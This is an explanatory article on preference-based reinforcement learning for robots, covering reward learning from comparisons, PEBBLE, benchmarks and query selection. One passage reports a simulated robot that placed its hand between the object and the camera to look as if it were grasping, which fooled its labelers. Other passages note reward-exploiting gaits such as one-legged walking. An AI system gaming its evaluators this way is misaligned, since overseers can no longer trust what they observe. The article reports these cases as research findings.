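# Preference-based reinforcement learning for robot control policies

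## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a machine a task by asking people which of two attempts they prefer. In robotics, the attempts are usually short video clips of a real or simulated robot. The person watching (the labeler) picks one clip, calls the two equal, or skips the pair. A program fits a numerical score to a few hundred or a few thousand such answers, and the robot then practices until its behavior scores well. The approach is a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error against a score that an engineer normally writes by hand. Researchers developed it for tasks where nobody manages to write a good score, and they now also use comparisons to adjust large robot models that have already learned from recorded data.

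Reinforcement learning divides a robot's behavior into small time steps. The *state* is the situation at one step, including joint angles, speeds, and the positions of objects. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as applying a torque at each motor, and the *policy* is the function that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount that makes later ones count less, and learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return. A *trajectory* is the record of everything the robot observed and did in one attempt, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, often a second or two.

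An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from what the current policy has just done and then discards the data, while an *off-policy* algorithm keeps old experience and learns from it again. Reusing experience saves a lot of robot time, but it causes problems when the stored rewards go out of date, which happens while the system is still learning the reward.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else is correct, but for many robot tasks it is useless at the start because a robot moving at random never succeeds. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes this problem on a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. With only the success reward, and both bricks starting on the table, the arm learned nothing. The experimenters therefore rewarded progress, giving 0.125 for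 getting the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for the finished stack, plus amounts that grew smoothly with closeness.

The programmed reward eventually worked, but several versions failed unexpectedly. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In a third, it flipped the brick over because the program computed the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

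Published reward functions can contain mistakes that are harder to notice than those visible in a robot arm's behavior. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used reward functions from the research literature to compare the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return.

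Even experts seem to make mistakes when they write rewards by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to train an agent in a small gridworld where it had to drink before it could eat. Of these, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not do the task they had in mind, and 68% wrote one that suited their choice of algorithm or settings and did worse with others. Booth and colleagues suggest that the experts rated how good each moment was on its own, whereas the algorithm adds the moments up, so a small reward becomes large if the agent can collect it two hundred times.

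Rewards for some tasks have become easier to specify. Those for humanoid walking have often had more than 20 terms, which Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, call hard to tune and brittle. They trained walking policies for two humanoid robots with fewer than ten terms, in 15 minutes on one graphics card. But walking at a commanded speed has a numerical target, while wiping a table gently does not. *RDA* (2026), which uses a language model to write and revise reward code, still describes hand-tuning for each task as slow, brittle and mostly trial and error.

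A reward can also fail in new surroundings. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that a designer has certain training scenarios in mind, and a reward that produces the right behavior in those may produce the wrong behavior on a type of terrain the designer never considered.

### Why ask for comparisons

A person who can't write a formula for the reward can often still watch two attempts and say which went better. The main alternatives are harder. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) notes that people struggle to score individual attempts reliably. A score of 6 has to mean the same thing after the robot has improved as it did before. Demonstrating the task takes skill and equipment, and may be impossible for a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

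*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, made comparisons a standard tool. They chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. This was their impression from running the labeling, and they did not test it in a controlled study.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) tested whether comparisons train a better reward than numerical scores, using a program in place of the human labeler. On simulated robots, a reward fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted directly to the true total score of each segment. The paper suggests this is probably because true scores vary widely in size, which makes them harder to predict than which segment is better. On Atari games, where rewards were clipped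 so that the model effectively predicted only their sign, neither method was consistently better.

Comparisons also help people who still write rewards by hand. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) had 11 practitioners choose between candidate reward functions, with and without a number showing how well each candidate agreed with a person's ranking of trajectories. When they saw the number, their success rate rose by 41%, where success meant picking a reward that trained a good policy. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses answers to comparisons to set the weights of a hand-written reward, whereas Christiano and colleagues learned the whole reward from comparisons.

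### From an answer to a reward

The reward model is a neural network, written $\hat r$, that takes an observation $o_t$ and an action $a_t$ and outputs a number. Nobody tells it what the number should be. The labeler only says which of two segments, $\sigma^1$ or $\sigma^2$, is better, so the method needs an assumption that connects rewards to answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests:

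$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first segment. The right side sums the predicted reward over each segment, giving totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, and raises $e$ to each total. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{R_1}$ gives $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, so the prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. Elo ratings in chess likewise use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

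Training then adjusts $\hat r$ so that the predictions fit the answers in the set $\mathcal D$ of labeled pairs. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in\mathcal D} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

Here $\mu$ represents the labeler's answer. If they chose the first segment, $\mu(1)=1$ and $\mu(2)=0$. If they answered "equal", $\mu(1)=\mu(2)=1/2$. The sum excludes skipped pairs.

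Suppose the reward model assigns a total reward of 2.0 to the first segment and 1.0 to the second. It then predicts a probability of $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) = 0.73$ that the labeler prefers the first. The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the labeler agrees and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if the labeler picks the second. Training widens the gap between the two totals after agreement and narrows it after disagreement. The gradient of the loss with respect to this gap has magnitude 0.27 after agreement and 0.73 after disagreement, so disagreement produces the larger correction. Over many pairs, the model learns to give more reward to whatever the preferred segments have in common.

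This procedure cannot recover every feature of a reward. For example, if both segments have $k$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises both totals by $kc$. The factor $e^{kc}$ cancels from the fraction, so the prediction does not change. In the earlier example, with 50 steps in each segment and $c = 0.1$, the totals rise from 2.0 and 1.0 to 7.0 and 6.0, and the probability is still 73%. The factor does not cancel when the segments have different lengths. If the second segment had 60 steps, both totals would be 7.0 and the predicted probability would drop to 50%.

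Labels on equal-length clips cannot fix the zero point of the reward. This is harmless if all attempts last equally long. If the robot can end an attempt early, however, adding a positive constant to the reward at every step encourages it to prolong the attempt, and adding a negative one encourages it to stop. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for the related reason that ending an episode when the robot falls already reveals part of the goal.

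Multiplying the reward does change the predictions. Doubling it in the example raises the lead to 2 and the prediction to 88%. The order of the two segments and the best policy stay the same, but the higher prediction implies a more consistent labeler. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a fixed standard deviation before training the policy on it.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also adjusts the formula to allow for labeling mistakes. Without this adjustment, if one clip's predicted total reward is 10 higher than the other's and the labeler presses the wrong key, the loss on that pair is about 10, enough for a single slip to distort the fit. The paper instead assumes that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 5%, so the loss on any label never exceeds about 3.

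### Act, ask, refit

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves it, using the reward model's output as the reward. The second picks pairs of segments from the policy's recent behavior and shows them to a person to compare, as clips one to two seconds long. The third refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and passes the new version back to the first. For the simulated robots, they used an on-policy algorithm, which discards old data and so works better with a reward that keeps changing.

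People have to keep comparing the robot's behaviors while it learns. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes collecting a quarter of the labels at the start, from a policy that moved at random, and the rest during training at a falling rate. Collecting all the labels at the start gave poor results, because the reward model was trained only on clumsy early behavior and its predictions about later behavior were unreliable. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

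Christiano and colleagues applied existing ideas at a larger scale, using neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom. Akrour and colleagues had used the same basic loop in 2012 and 2014, but on problems with at most four degrees of freedom, with hand-coded features and comparisons of whole trajectories. Wilson and colleagues (2012) had compared short segments, but their answers came from a simulated labeler. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) had studied reinforcement learning from preferences as a general problem.

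Christiano and colleagues' main robot experiment covered eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, including a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and an arm reaching for a dot. The policy that learned from comparisons was trained without access to the tasks' built-in rewards. The researchers used those rewards to score the results and, in the runs without human labelers, to generate synthetic labels that favored whichever segment had earned the higher built-in reward. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the built-in reward in all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behavior that usually leads to success.

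Christiano and colleagues state the 700-label result without separating human from synthetic labels, but the synthetic curves average five runs, while the human curves show a single run per task. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. People took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 labels take roughly an hour.

Most of the labelers were contractors with written instructions. For the hopper, the instructions were to prioritize moving right and use height to break ties. This is close to the reward the benchmark already had, so the experiment shows that a person can pass on a known goal through comparisons.

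For goals without a reward function, the evidence consists of demonstrations of the learned behavior. The hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from about 900 comparisons, which one of the experimenters answered in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, reports that writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. It supports that judgment only with videos of the two flips, not with a score.

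The same post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The labelers rewarded this behavior because they judged it by how it looked. Adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge, solved the problem in that case.

The backflip required little human time but a lot of robot time. By OpenAI's figures, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience, which passes quickly in a simulator but would mean 70 hours of wear and supervision on a physical robot. Eight years later, *SENIOR* (2025) still identifies the number of labels and the amount of practice required as the limits on the approach.

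### Scripted teachers and the benchmarks

Researchers now usually test new methods with a *scripted teacher*, the kind of program that stood in for the labeler in these experiments. It adds up the *ground-truth reward*, the hand-written reward that comes with the task, over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, starts from this perfect teacher and adds faults one at a time. One version answers wrongly 10% of the time. Another gives more weight to the end of the segment, a third skips pairs in which neither segment achieves much, and a fourth declares close pairs equal. The noisiest version draws its answers at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

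Three benchmarks recur in this literature. In the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a policy learns to move simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker or a quadruped. In Meta-World, it controls a simulated robot arm in tabletop tasks such as pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole. D4RL provides fixed datasets of recorded behavior with rewards, for learning without further practice, though some of these datasets require hardly any reward information.

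On DMControl, Lee and colleagues divide a method's return by that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the ground-truth reward, so 1.0 means that learning from comparisons did equally well. On Meta-World, they report how often the robot arm succeeds at its task.

Using a program as the labeler makes research fast. The program answers immediately and for free, every method is tested with the same labeler, and the hidden reward gives an exact score. But every one of these tasks already has a reward that works, whereas human preferences are meant for tasks that don't. The perfect teacher also judges a segment by its summed reward, exactly as the learner assumes, while a person may judge it by how it ended or by its worst moment.

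The ground-truth reward can include terms that a viewer cannot judge. The standard MuJoCo tasks penalize large motor torques, which do not show on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties. A scripted teacher that keeps them can rank two clips by a difference that a human viewer could not see.

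## Training online: exploratory pre-training and relabeling old experience

Christiano and colleagues trained their hopper with an on-policy algorithm that discarded old experience, and it needed about 70 hours of simulated practice to learn its backflip. PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues published in 2021, keeps all of the robot's experience and learns from it repeatedly. Both methods work *online*, meaning that the robot keeps practicing while the labels come in.

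A new policy acts at random, so a labeler comparing two clips of a robot twitching on the floor has no good reason to prefer either. Each new batch of labels also changes the reward model, so the rewards stored with old experience go out of date. PEBBLE therefore lets the robot explore before labeling starts, and it recomputes every stored reward whenever the reward model changes.

### Exploring before the first question

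During this first phase there is no task and no labeler. The robot earns a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Lee and colleagues want to raise the entropy of the states, $\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$, where $p(s)$ is the probability density of finding the robot in state $s$. Entropy is high when the robot divides its time among many different states and low when it stays near a few. Nobody can compute $p(s)$ directly for a robot with many joints, but the distances between stored states give an estimate, since states crowd together where $p$ is high. This leads to a simple bonus:

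$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbor of $s_t$ in the *replay buffer*, the store of everything the robot has experienced.

Suppose a cart moves on a three-meter track, its position is the whole state, and $k=1$. If the buffer holds the positions 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, each of the first three has a neighbor 0.1 meters away and gets a bonus of $\log 0.1 = -2.30$. The position at 3.0 is 2.8 meters from its nearest neighbor and gets $\log 2.8 = 1.03$, so the learning algorithm pushes the cart toward the far end. Once the cart has also visited 2.9, the bonus at 3.0 drops to $-2.30$. The middle of the track is then more attractive than the far end, since a visit to 1.5 would get $\log 1.3 = 0.26$. The four original positions have an average bonus of $-1.47$, while four evenly spaced positions, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, would average 0.

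The bonus does not depend on the task, so a useless new state is rewarded as much as a useful one. It is meant to give the labeler varied clips to compare. In PEBBLE this pre-training phase lasts 10,000 time steps, which Lee and colleagues include in the training time they report.

### Reusing experience while the reward changes

PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. SAC's *critic* is a network $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and its *actor* is the policy, which learns to choose actions with high predicted returns. SAC also rewards the actor for keeping its actions somewhat random. This action entropy is different from the state entropy used in pre-training, which measures how widely the robot explores different states.

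The critic learns from steps drawn at random from the buffer. For each one, training moves $Q(s_t,a_t)$ toward the target

$$r_t + \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1})$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $\bar V(s_{t+1})$ is an estimate of the value of the next state. The stored reward $r_t$ goes straight into this target. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.8 to a step in which a four-legged robot rolled onto its back, and later labels brought that score down to −0.3. If the buffer still holds 0.8, the critic goes on learning that rolling over pays. Other steps in the buffer carry rewards from other versions of the model, so the critic has to fit several conflicting rewards at once.

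After each update of the reward model, PEBBLE uses the new model to recompute the reward of every stored step. This takes some computation, but no robot time or labels. Relabeling also makes the exploration data useful for the task. Those steps enter the buffer with the entropy bonus as their reward, and the first relabeling replaces it with the learned reward.

The full procedure runs in this order:

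1. Explore for 10,000 steps with the entropy bonus, and keep both the buffer and the policy.
2. Select pairs of segments from the buffer and ask the teacher to compare them. By default PEBBLE picks pairs for which the predicted preference is close to 50–50.
3. Refit the reward model, an ensemble of three small networks, to all the labels so far.
4. Relabel the whole buffer with the new reward model.
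5. Let the policy act, store each new step with its current reward, and train the actor and critic on random samples from the buffer.
6. Return to step 2 after a fixed number of steps.

On the DMControl tasks, the interval between sessions was 20,000 steps, or roughly 20 episodes. The simulated walker task had a budget of 1,400 labels, enough for ten sessions of 140 questions each.

### Results with a scripted teacher

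Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' method using PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. They used a perfect scripted teacher and ran every configuration ten times. They also compared each method with its own learning algorithm trained directly on the ground-truth reward.

On three DMControl tasks (a running cheetah, a walking biped and a walking quadruped), PEBBLE with 1,400 labels reached the same return as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. Adding the exploration phase improved Preference PPO on the biped and the quadruped, so exploration also helps an on-policy learner.

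PEBBLE matched SAC's success rate on six Meta-World tasks and beat Preference PPO on all six, but these tasks required far more labels. It used 2,500 to 10,000 labels on four tasks, including closing a drawer and opening a door, and 25,000 or 50,000 on sweeping an object into a hole and opening a drawer. One person working at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' labelers would need 42 to 69 hours to provide 50,000 labels. Later work reduced the number of labels needed by first training the reward model on related tasks.

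PEBBLE does much worse when it gets only as many labels as a person could give in about an hour. In the *SENIOR* experiments, which also used a scripted teacher, it received 250 to 1,000 labels per task and averaged 53% success across six Meta-World tasks after a million steps. On the window-opening task, with 250 labels, it succeeded 20% of the time.

PEBBLE differs from Preference PPO in its exploration phase, off-policy learning and way of choosing questions, so comparing the two does not show which change mattered. Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on the quadruped with 1,400 labels. Relabeling gave a large improvement over keeping the old rewards, and adding exploration made learning faster and raised the final return. They ran this test on one task and reported learning curves without summary numbers. They also found that the quadruped learned more from labels on longer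 segments than from labels on single time steps, probably because longer clips show the context.

### Behaviors taught by people

Lee and colleagues also acted as the teachers, comparing one-second clips for at most an hour per behavior. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 comparisons, a quadruped to wave a front leg with 200, and a hopper to do a backflip with 50. They could also train the same robot to wave a different leg or to spin in the opposite direction.

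Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons to teach a backflip, and the later work used 50. The drop is encouraging but hard to interpret, because neither group scored the flips and the people answering the comparisons had designed the method. The evidence for all these behaviors is video.

A two-legged walker trained on the benchmark reward earned the maximum score while walking on only one leg. Lee and colleagues used 200 human comparisons to train it to walk on both. A perfect scripted teacher could not have taught this, because it judges by the benchmark reward, which already gave the one-legged gait the maximum score.

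### Where the recipe breaks

Walking is repetitive, so almost any one-second clip shows most of what matters. Many household tasks are sequences of steps, and PEBBLE performs less well on those. In *Skill Preferences*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated seven-jointed arm in a kitchen, where it had to complete one, two or three jobs in a row, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. On all six tasks, their method beat a version of PEBBLE that began by imitating expert recordings instead of exploring.

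*Skill Preferences* first learns *skills*, chunks of ten actions, from a mixture of expert and random recordings, using labels on 120 trajectories to identify which recordings are worth learning from. The policy then chooses among skills instead of single actions, and the teacher compares sequences of skills. Most tasks needed another 300 to 1,000 labels, all from a program that chose whichever segment had moved closer to the finished state. Wang and colleagues kept PEBBLE's relabeling but, unlike Lee and colleagues, found that segment length made no difference.

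Tasks that require a sequence of steps remain difficult for newer methods related to PEBBLE. In the Meta-World task Hammer, the arm must pick up a hammer before striking with it. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested two of these methods on Hammer with a scripted teacher. RUNE, which adds a bonus for states where the reward models disagree, averaged 4.6% success over a million training steps. MRN, which adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting critic predicts the labels, averaged 7.5%.

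Practice on a physical robot is slow, and an arm that seeks out unfamiliar states can hit things. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, tried to move most of the practice into a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The robot can then plan with the model, and the labeler can compare predicted trajectories that no robot has carried out.

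On a simple simulated maze with 60 labels, PEBBLE needed 200 training attempts to reach 100% success, while the new method needed 30. These counts exclude the 1,000 attempts used to collect data for the new method's dynamics model and the 150 in PEBBLE's exploration phase. With those included, PEBBLE used 350 attempts and the new method used 1,030. The dynamics model saves robot time only if later users or tasks can share it, which Liu and colleagues give as one of its main advantages. When the robot saw the maze as an image, PEBBLE failed completely, even after 5,000 exploratory and 3,300 training attempts, while the new method reached 25% success, or 69% with ten demonstrations. All the labels in these experiments came from a program that made no mistakes.

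Researchers often avoid practice on hardware by training in simulation and copying the policy to a real arm, but the policy can perform worse there. In the *SENIOR* experiments, PEBBLE's best policy opened a door in 95% of simulated attempts but only 50% of real ones, and closed a box in 50% of simulated attempts and 10% of real ones.

### What later methods keep

Some recent work uses all of PEBBLE. *PRIMT* (2025), which gets its feedback from large pretrained models instead of people, uses PEBBLE's exploration phase, SAC and relabeling for every method it compares. Other methods almost always keep the relabeling but change how the robot explores.

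*SENIOR* keeps a 9,000-step exploration phase, then adds a second bonus during training for positions that are common in the preference data but rare in the robot's own experience. Unlike the entropy bonus, this directs exploration toward the task. Adding this bonus and a new way of choosing questions to PEBBLE raised average success on the six Meta-World tasks from 53% to 86%.

UBP2, a method from Nabail and colleagues, has no separate exploration phase. It learns the dynamics, the reward and the value of states from scratch, using several networks for each. Until the labels run out, it plans by choosing imagined trajectories with high predicted reward or high uncertainty. Its success rate, averaged over training on ten Meta-World tasks, was 76%, against about 61% for RUNE and 62% for MRN. On Hammer, UBP2's rate was 30%. A version without the uncertainty terms or the matching choice of questions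 averaged 63%, so planning with a learned model contributed little by itself. UBP2's buffer stores no rewards. The current reward model computes them each time training uses a stored step, which has the same effect as relabeling.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, replace exploration with a rough reward that someone writes in advance. The full reward is

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a))$$

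where $r^0$ is the rough reward, such as the negative distance from the robot's hand to the object, and $r'$ is a correction learned from comparisons. The rest of the method is close to PEBBLE, with SAC, three reward networks and full relabeling. On two Meta-World tasks, the rough reward alone reached at most 60% success, and adding the correction brought it to 100%. When Cao and colleagues set the rough reward to zero, their method lagged behind PEBBLE early in training, which they attribute to the missing exploration phase.

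They then trained policies in simulation with synthetic labels and tested them on a real Franka arm. After the longest training reported for each task, PEBBLE did nearly as well as the new method at reaching (95% against 100%) and at pushing a block (90% against 95%). When the task was to pick up the block and carry it to a goal, PEBBLE scored 0% and the new method 95%. The rough reward in that task drew the hand to the block, which has to happen first.

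Cao and colleagues also had five volunteers provide 400 labels for a simulated window-opening task. PEBBLE performed poorly with so few labels, and the new method learned faster and succeeded more often. The volunteers saw each clip's cumulative reward displayed above it, so their answers were not based only on the robot's behavior.

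## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A DMControl episode lasts 1,000 steps, so after a million steps of practice PEBBLE's buffer holds about 950,000 50-step segments, which make more than 400 billion possible pairs. The labeler will answer perhaps a thousand comparisons. A *query-selection* rule is meant to choose the pairs that would improve the reward model most. Lee and colleagues note in B-Pref that finding the best set is computationally intractable. The usual shortcut is to draw a large batch of pairs at random, score each one, and show the labeler the highest-scoring pairs.

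### Scoring a pair

*Uniform* selection picks pairs at random, without scoring them. The scoring rules rely on the reward model's own predictions. PEBBLE's three reward networks learn from the same labels but start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to differ mainly on behavior that the labels don't cover.

Write $P_i$ for network $i$'s predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first segment, and $\bar P$ for the average of these predictions over $M$ networks. *Entropy* selection looks for pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict:

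$$H(\bar P) = -\bar P \log_2 \bar P - (1-\bar P)\log_2(1-\bar P)$$

This is 1 bit when the prediction is 50% and falls to 0 as it approaches 0% or 100%. It works without an ensemble, and Lee and colleagues compute it from a single network. *Disagreement* selection uses the variance of the networks' predictions:

$$\mathrm{Var}(P) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (P_i - \bar P)^2$$

*Information-gain* selection estimates how much an answer would reveal about which network is right:

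$$I = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i H(P_i)$$

Suppose three networks make these predictions for two pairs:

| | Predictions | Average | Entropy | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.107 | 0.354 bits |
| Pair B | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.0003 | 0.0008 bits |

Entropy scores the two pairs the same because it depends only on the networks' average prediction, while disagreement and information gain both score pair A much higher. If the three networks start out equally likely to be right and the labeler prefers the first segment of pair A, Bayes' rule changes their probabilities of being right to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The same answer on pair B changes them only to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. That label provides little information about which network is right, because all three already give the two segments of pair B nearly even odds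 of being preferred.

Variance and information gain can also rank pairs differently. Predictions of 0.89 and 0.99 from two networks have the same variance as predictions of 0.5 and 0.6, but their information gain is about five times larger, because an unexpected answer would be strong evidence against the more confident network.

Later methods most often use disagreement to choose comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared several rules using PEBBLE on the simulated quadruped, with ten runs each. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement throughout because it interprets that comparison as showing that disagreement reliably produced the best policies.

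### Disagreement as a reason to explore

A selection rule can only choose among behaviors that the robot has already tried. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use disagreement to influence what the robot tries next. Their method, RUNE, measures the networks' spread on the reward for a single step, whereas disagreement selection measures their spread on the outcome of a pair. The policy trains on

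$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

where $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the average and standard deviation of the networks' predicted rewards, and $\rho$ sets how fast the bonus fades. Liang and colleagues start with $\beta_0 = 0.05$.

Suppose the networks predict rewards of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2 for one action and all predict 0.21 for another. The first action's predictions have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so its reward plus bonus is initially 0.216, higher than the second action's 0.21. Its total falls to 0.208 once $\beta_t$ has halved, which takes about 7,000 steps with $\rho = 0.0001$, the middle of the three decay rates tested for RUNE. PEBBLE's exploration bonus favors any unfamiliar state, while RUNE's favors states and actions whose reward is still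 uncertain given the labels so far.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE and tested it with a perfect scripted teacher, using five runs per setting. These are the final success rates on six Meta-World tasks at the smaller of two feedback budgets, with standard deviations:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 500 | 80% ± 40 | 100% ± 0 |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% ± 28 | 99% ± 2 |
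| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% ± 20 | 100% ± 0 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% ± 45 | 80% ± 40 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% ± 8 | 99% ± 2 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% ± 8 | 90% ± 14 |

Adding RUNE to PEBBLE raises the average from 82% to 95%. PEBBLE alone averaged 90% with twice as many labels, so RUNE did better with half as many. The differences on single tasks are less certain. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give a result of 80% ± 40, so the gain on Door Close could come from one run out of five. Liang and colleagues also tuned the decay rate and reported the best results.

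Policies learned faster with RUNE than with three other exploration bonuses, including one based, like PEBBLE's, on state entropy. On Door Open, RUNE's learned reward was also closer to the ground-truth reward than PEBBLE's, by a measure that compares reward functions directly.

### Pairs that people cannot tell apart

A perfect scripted teacher can rank two segments even when their total rewards are almost equal, but a person watching two nearly identical clips has to guess. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) argue in *S-EPOA* that disagreement selection tends to choose these hard-to-distinguish pairs.

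Their argument starts with two segments whose true total rewards differ by a lead $\Delta$. Each network estimates each total with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation $c$, and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to its two estimates. The variance of the predicted preference across networks is then approximately

$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \mu(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}}, \qquad t = \sqrt{1+\frac{\pi c^2}{4}}$$

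Only $\mu$ depends on the lead, and $\mu(1-\mu)$ is largest at $\mu = 1/2$, when the segments are tied. With $c = 1$, the variance is 0.063 for a tie, 0.038 for a lead of 2 and 0.011 for a lead of 4. It falls because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the lead grows. Overestimating the lead by 1 moves the prediction from 50% to 73% when the segments are tied, but only from 98% to 99% when the true lead is 4.

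The proof assumes the same error $c$ for every segment. This is a strong assumption, because ensembles are usually used on the basis that their errors are larger on unfamiliar behavior. If an unfamiliar pair has $c = 3$ and a lead of 2, the formula gives 0.143, more than twice the value for a familiar tie. Selecting by disagreement therefore favors near-ties among equally familiar pairs, but it can still choose an unfamiliar pair in which one segment is clearly ahead.

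To test how accurately people label comparisons, Mu and colleagues labeled 60 themselves at each of several reward differences. Their answers matched the ground truth less often as the difference shrank. They knew the tasks well, so other people might do worse.

They then built a scripted teacher with the same weakness. It answers at random if the full trajectories that the two segments came from differ in return by less than a set fraction of the recent average return. With that fraction at 30%, the teacher could distinguish only 24% to 36% of the pairs that disagreement selected on four DMControl tasks, and it labeled the rest at random. Mu and colleagues measured this share for disagreement and for their own rule but not for random pairs, so their results don't show whether disagreement finds fewer distinguishable pairs than random selection does.

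Their remedy changes both the robot's early practice and the choice of pairs. Before any labeling, the policy learns a range of *skills*. A skill here is a setting $z$ that the policy receives as an extra input, and each setting should produce recognizably different behavior. To encourage this, the robot earns a bonus for reaching states that are typical of its current skill and rare overall. A second network, $R_\theta(z)$, then learns to predict the total learned reward that each skill earns. The score for a pair of segments produced by skills $z_0$ and $z_1$ is

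$$I(\sigma_0,\sigma_1) = \big(1+|R_\theta(z_0)-R_\theta(z_1)|\big)\cdot\big(1+\mathrm{Var}(P)\big)$$

with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A near-tie with maximum disagreement scores 2, while a pair with the largest difference between skills and half the maximum disagreement scores 3.

The new rule raised the share of distinguishable pairs from 33% to 48% on the running cheetah and from 24% to 46% on the running walker. The gains on the quadruped were small, from 36% to 38% for walking and from 25% to 29% for running. With the noisy teacher, Mu and colleagues compared their method, S-EPOA, with SURF, a PEBBLE variant that adds labels from its own model. S-EPOA's return was 444 and SURF's was 404 with 500 labels. With 2,000 labels, the returns were 507 and 488.

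It is unclear how much of this gain comes from asking better questions. The skill-learning phase lasted 500,000 to a million steps, while PEBBLE's pre-training in the same study lasted 9,000. On the running quadruped, skill pre-training also improved results when comparisons were chosen by ordinary disagreement selection, and S-EPOA learned faster even with a teacher that made no mistakes.

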